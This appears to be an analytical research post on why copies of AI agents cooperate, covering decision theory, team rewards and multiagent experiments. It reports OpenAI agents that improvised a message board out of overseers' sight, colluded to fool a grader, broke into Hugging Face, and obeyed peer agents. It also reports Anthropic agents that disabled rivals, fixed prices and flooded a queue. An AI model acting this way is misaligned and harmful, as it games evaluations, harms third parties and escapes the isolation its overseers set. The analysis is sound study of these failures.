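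| The other player is a different company's model that reliably chooses alike | Cooperates | Defects |
| Defecting against a cooperator pays 10, and the model thinks its copy will probably cooperate | Cooperates | Defects |

In the last row, the model that counts both payoffs defects because the total is 9 if only one copy cooperates and 2 if both do. The other model cooperates if it thinks its copy is likely enough to make the same choice. If it initially thinks its copy is equally likely to cooperate or defect, its estimate of the chance that the copy cooperates has to be more than 83 percentage points higher when it cooperates than when it defects. Half of Kimi's training prompts have this structure, so researchers could use them to distinguish the two reasons without inventing new games.

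The test in the second row has a weakness, because a model can cooperate in it without caring about its copy. Suppose the model chooses a policy as UDT recommends, as if it might have been either player. If it cooperates after learning that its copy cooperated, both players get 1 point. If it defects, one gets 2 and the other loses 1, for an average of half a point each. The model therefore cooperates, because that gives the higher average.

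A team reward credits each instance with both payoffs, so it strengthens cooperation in the standard game whichever of the two reasons lies behind it, which makes them hard to separate. An individual reward discourages both, so training on it may have made Kimi less concerned about its copy as well as more sympathetic to CDT, but the researchers measured only its views on decision theory. At step 1, Kimi reasons mostly about the points it would earn itself, so concern for the copy probably wasn't its main reason for cooperating on that prompt.

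*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* distinguishes a model that seeks reward only for the current episode from one that seeks it for a wider "self", such as every model with the same weights. Both would work towards a team reward, but they would act differently after training if a copy had a separate reward. Only the model with the wider goal would give up some of its own reward to help that copy, even if the copy had no choice to make.

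Ordinary subagent training may not teach either reason very strongly. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* argues that a team reward teaches self-sacrifice only if each instance has its own score to lose. A subagent in the malaria search returns a table to its orchestrator and has no separate score, so it never has to choose between its own result and the team's. A commenter on the post suggests that an agent in the habit of following instructions could still give up its own score if another agent told it to. It could do this without predicting what its copies would do or caring about their payoffs.

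## What large groups of agents did in 2026, and whether team training explains it

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test on which each agent was supposed to work alone. They found a way to exchange messages, tried to cheat the test together, and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for clues about how the test was scored. Unlike a subagent, which has no separate score to give up for its team, each of these agents had its own score, and some risked theirs to help the others.

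*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did and wrote. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices and used about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning the agents wrote before acting. OpenAI published its own technical report the same month.

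### A message board with 1,200 users

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them used a message board that one agent had improvised, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran one internal research model and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, so most were copies of one another.

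About 700 agents took part in the attack, or 58 per cent of the board's users. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack gathered pace, more than 90 per cent took part.

The agents that used the board weren't a typical sample. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among them. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part. The figures therefore describe agents that were stuck, had plenty of time and could hear from others in the same position.

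These agents had different tasks but soon shared the goal of fooling a grader. They had worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks as intended, but they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them. Hundreds of them spent days looking for a way to fool it. Wijk and colleagues say this belief was mistaken because OpenAI used no such grader. The agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they had.

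The agents divided this work much as an orchestrator divides a search. One agent, PHASEONE[big], sent about 10 per cent of the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. Agents also claimed jobs, asked others to hold off and vetoed plans.

In one case, the agent responsible for a shared file stopped answering and the file disappeared. A teammate had a backup, but the team had agreed that only one agent would write the file. The teammate looked for a precedent and found that another agent had once waited and then taken over. It then announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The team had a convention, and the teammate used messages to handle a case the convention didn't cover. It didn't need to work out what it would have wanted in the silent agent's place.

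### What the agents wrote about one another

Agents were often excited to discover the board ("We've found other agents!"), and they called the other users "peers" or "the collective". Some also called each other "exact duplicates", but they meant that they had the same task. PHASEONE10841, which started the board, used the phrase when PHASEONE[big] arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, and it gave PHASEONE[big] its notes.

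None of the reasoning quoted in the main text of the report by Wijk and colleagues describes the other agents as copies of the same model, or shows an agent predicting what another will do from what it would do itself. A few passages come close. Before posting its first message, PHASEONE10841 reasoned that other agents might have the same or related tasks, so "we could leave/find messages" in the place it had been exploring. A note is useful only if others look where it was left, so the agent may have guessed that others would search there because it had. But it had already seen signs of other agents using the same system, so it may have relied on those instead.

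When the replies arrived, PHASEONE10841 concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, but its own message had prompted the replies. It evidently found it easy to believe that the others had independently had the same idea, though it didn't say this was because they were like itself.

Another agent invented a personal mailbox where peers could leave it messages. A few minutes later, it tried to leave a message in a peer's mailbox, but the peer hadn't created one. It might have expected the peer to adopt the idea, as it would have itself, or it might just have been checking. A different agent had invented mailboxes about five hours earlier, apparently independently. Copies do have the same ideas, but neither agent had to expect this of the other to invent mailboxes.

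Some agents asked other agents for their views when they could have tried to predict them. One considered emailing a dataset's owner for access, noted that this might count as social engineering, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the plan for that reason, and the first agent complied. Later, after an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, 19 of them had published keys and signed 429 messages. Although the agents were copies, they could still be confused about who had said what, and at least one considered that a message might come from a malicious peer.

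The missing quotation is only weak evidence that agents didn't predict others from themselves, and a dedicated search might find examples. Wijk and colleagues ran twelve automated searches over the transcripts, for behaviour such as helping peers or deceiving humans, but none for this kind of prediction. They also left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

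### Giving up a score for the group

An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it couldn't normally learn how the scoring worked. An agent called 49903 suggested that agents about to submit leave behind a small program that would report to the board on the scoring. An agent that did this could fail its task if the program malfunctioned, and it would no longer be running to use the results. Several agents tried it anyway. One reasoned that it would never see the evidence but that helping would be altruistic.

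The idea faded until PHASEONE[big] took it up and appointed recruiters to look for agents with little budget left. One recruit's program eventually revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. By then 49903 had backed out and deleted its own, more ambitious program minutes before it was going to submit it, having estimated that the program might carry a risk of more than 20 per cent.

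In other, more demanding experiments, some agents agreed to shut down the program they were supposed to be working on, which they could not restore if the experiment failed. One was told to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". KAM1196A promised to take part in a test like this and then tried to delay it. A recruiter replied that KAM1196A's score was already lost and that the result would help hundreds of others. KAM1196A hesitated over its remaining budget but seems to have been persuaded by fairness and the total benefit. In an earlier experiment on restarting the agents' working environments, agent 53927 accepted a request to try something that might crash its run. Its transcript ends there, and it never reported back.

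It is hard to say how much these agents thought they were giving up, because many believed the imaginary grader would disqualify them whatever they did. EARLY[big], which had a very large budget left, agreed to end its run after deciding that its chances might already be near zero. Since the grader didn't exist, such agents may have given up a real chance of full marks, but their motives depend on what they believed.

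Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2 per cent chance of passing, and that an experiment has a 1 per cent chance of finding a method that would let 300 others pass. If it volunteers for the experiment, it loses 0.02 points on average and the others gain 3 in total. It would volunteer even if it valued a peer's point at only one hundredth of its own. So the sacrifices are evidence that agents gave some weight to their peers, or to their peers' requests, but not that they valued everyone's score equally.

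### What is known about the training

OpenAI says it trained the internal model for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other capabilities. Its frontier models can start a small number of subagents and exchange information with them through the collaboration tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool improvised their own communication channels during training, and training reinforced this. OpenAI believes the behaviour generalised from training with the tool, where collaboration is useful.

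In one training run that contributed to the model, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents weren't meant to share, rose sharply. The model was also in training while agents were using an earlier improvised message board, which began in May. It could therefore have learned directly to look for other agents.

None of this shows whether agents were rewarded for their own success or their group's. OpenAI doesn't say whether agents in a group received a joint score, and Wijk and colleagues note that OpenAI redacted some details of how the model was trained.

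Individual rewards could also teach agents to share, even without any reward for a peer's success. In an invented example from OpenAI, an agent sends a message offering the answer to one question and asking for the answer to another. If a peer replies and the first agent succeeds at its task, an algorithm that credits every token in a successful attempt equally, as GRPO does, reinforces the offer along with the request. This is a less convincing explanation for agents that wreck their own attempts, because those attempts would usually fail and receive a negative advantage.

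### Competing explanations

Several explanations fit an agent that shares what it knows. They differ more clearly on when it should risk its own score.

| Explanation | An agent should risk its own score when |
|---|---|
| It learned from a team reward | it expects the group to gain more than it loses |
| It learned to follow instructions | another agent asks it to |
| It imitates its peers | it sees them doing the same |
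| It shares an interest with its peers | it expects to benefit from the result itself |
| It infers others' choices from its own | it would want every agent in its position to do so |

The forum post on reward sacrifice mentioned earlier suggests that OpenAI used a team reward, training groups in which each agent submitted its own answer and received the group's total score. If three of five agents answered correctly, all five would get 3 points. An agent that gave up a correct answer so that two teammates could succeed would raise the total, and therefore its own reward, by 1. Agents trained like this might keep helping in a test where nobody shares a score, because helping had raised their reward in training. The post also reports that Cotra described in an interview some agents that had solved their tasks legitimately and still helped the others, which shared interest doesn't explain well.

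KAM1196A's appeal to the total benefit fits this account, but 49903's decision fits it less well. If 49903 had valued each of a hundred peers' scores as much as its own, even a 1 per cent chance of helping all of them would have outweighed a 20 per cent risk of failing. But it might have thought that the board already had enough information and the experiment would help hardly anyone.

A comment on the post gives the instruction-following explanation, in which subagents learn to treat instructions in their surroundings as a guide to what will be rewarded, without considering the larger goal. The commenter compares them to ants, which follow scent trails and can be led astray by other species that imitate the signals. This would explain why recruiters were so effective. KAM1196A reasoned at one point that "We should obey collective", and Wijk and colleagues think agents may have taken requests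 on the board as instructions. The explanation fits less well with some of the early volunteers, who acted on a suggestion without a recruiter pressing them, and with 49903, which withdrew from its own project. The commenter concludes that neither account is complete.

Imitation probably helped the attack spread. Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task's scope but continued because its task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it. The rise doesn't prove imitation, because the demonstration also made the attack look more useful, and agents deciding independently might have joined at the same time.

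Shared interest is enough to explain why most agents joined. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. By its classification, 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts, 25 were responding to an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers. An agent could have several reasons, and the researchers didn't check the classifications in detail. The main cases that shared interest doesn't explain are agents that shared discoveries that were no use to them, or ended their runs for information they would never see.

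An agent that inferred its copies' choices from its own could also have volunteered. The agents might all expect to benefit from a rule that those near the end of their budgets run the risky experiments, because none knows beforehand which will run out first. UDT could recommend such a rule. But the volunteers quoted in the report wrote about altruism, commitments and the group's benefit, not about what others in their position would decide. Recruiters also chose volunteers individually, so no agent had to worry that every copy would volunteer at once.

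Given the training OpenAI describes, the agents quite likely learned a tendency to cooperate. Team reward could have produced it, as the forum post suggests, but so could rewards for following instructions or for exchanging answers.

### What Anthropic's agents did

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports more controlled experiments, also from August. In one, 45 agents running the same model looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each had its own virtual machine, the same prompt, and access to a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. Anthropic compared them with agents that searched assigned parts of the code independently.

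| Claude Mythos Preview | Flaws found | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| 45 agents with a forum | 266 | 27 million |
| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million |

The group found about three times as many flaws per token as the independent agents, but roughly half of its flaws were outside the core directories to which the independent agents were confined. Within those directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable per token. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the group was partly finding different flaws. Its members built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, but they rarely depended on one another's work.

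Agents did worse when their work overlapped. Anthropic asked groups of up to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours. Groups running Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 proposed many conflicting changes to the shared code and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mostly by having each agent keep to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files extensively and merged most of its changes. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

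Copies also made the same choices when variety would have been better. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked the members of a group to each create something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. They could have used their messages to avoid this, but didn't.

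Anthropic easily produced conflict between three instances of one model by telling each to rewrite the same program in a different language, without telling them about each other. The instances quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they disabled one another's accounts and programs. An instance might have guessed that its rival had an instruction like its own if it had asked what would make it act the same way. Instances that recognised the conflicting instructions often agreed a truce. Mythos 5 instances did so in 98 per cent of 120 runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled.

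The weaker cooperation in Anthropic's experiments is poor evidence that OpenAI trained its agents on a team reward, though the forum post cites it as further support. Anthropic doesn't say how it trained its models, and its rival programmers had incompatible goals, whereas OpenAI's agents were all seeking the same cheat. Anthropic's agents cooperated fairly well when they had a common goal and work they could divide, as in the search for flaws.

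### Cooperation with and without messages

An agent that can read what its copies have done learns little more from its own choice. On OpenAI's board, 53 agents had posted within three hours of the first message. Suppose a newcomer starts out thinking every rate of cooperation equally likely, then sees 53 earlier choices by copies in its situation. Its own choice would then change its estimate of the next copy's chance of cooperating by only 1/56, or less than 2 percentage points, by the formula given earlier. An EDT agent and a CDT agent would therefore behave almost identically on the board, even if each agent were scored individually. So the agents' cooperation is weak evidence that any of them was predicting others from its own choice.

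Messages don't always lead copies to cooperate. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could communicate all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward. If they had expected to match one another, and each had taken its own choice as evidence of what the others would choose, they would have had a reason to keep cooperating. Anthropic doesn't publish the payoffs or the agents' reasoning for this game, so we can't tell whether the agents expected to match.

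In another of Anthropic's games, between three and eight agents sold the same product and each tried to maximise its own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and even without one they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Silent cooperation between copies could explain the matching, but so could causal reasoning, because the game was repeated and an agent might keep its price high for fear that the others would respond to a cut.

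In the clearest case without communication, Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that submitted requests up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Submitting faster may help a single agent if the others don't change what they do. But an agent that expected every copy to do the same would have seen that together they would block the queue.
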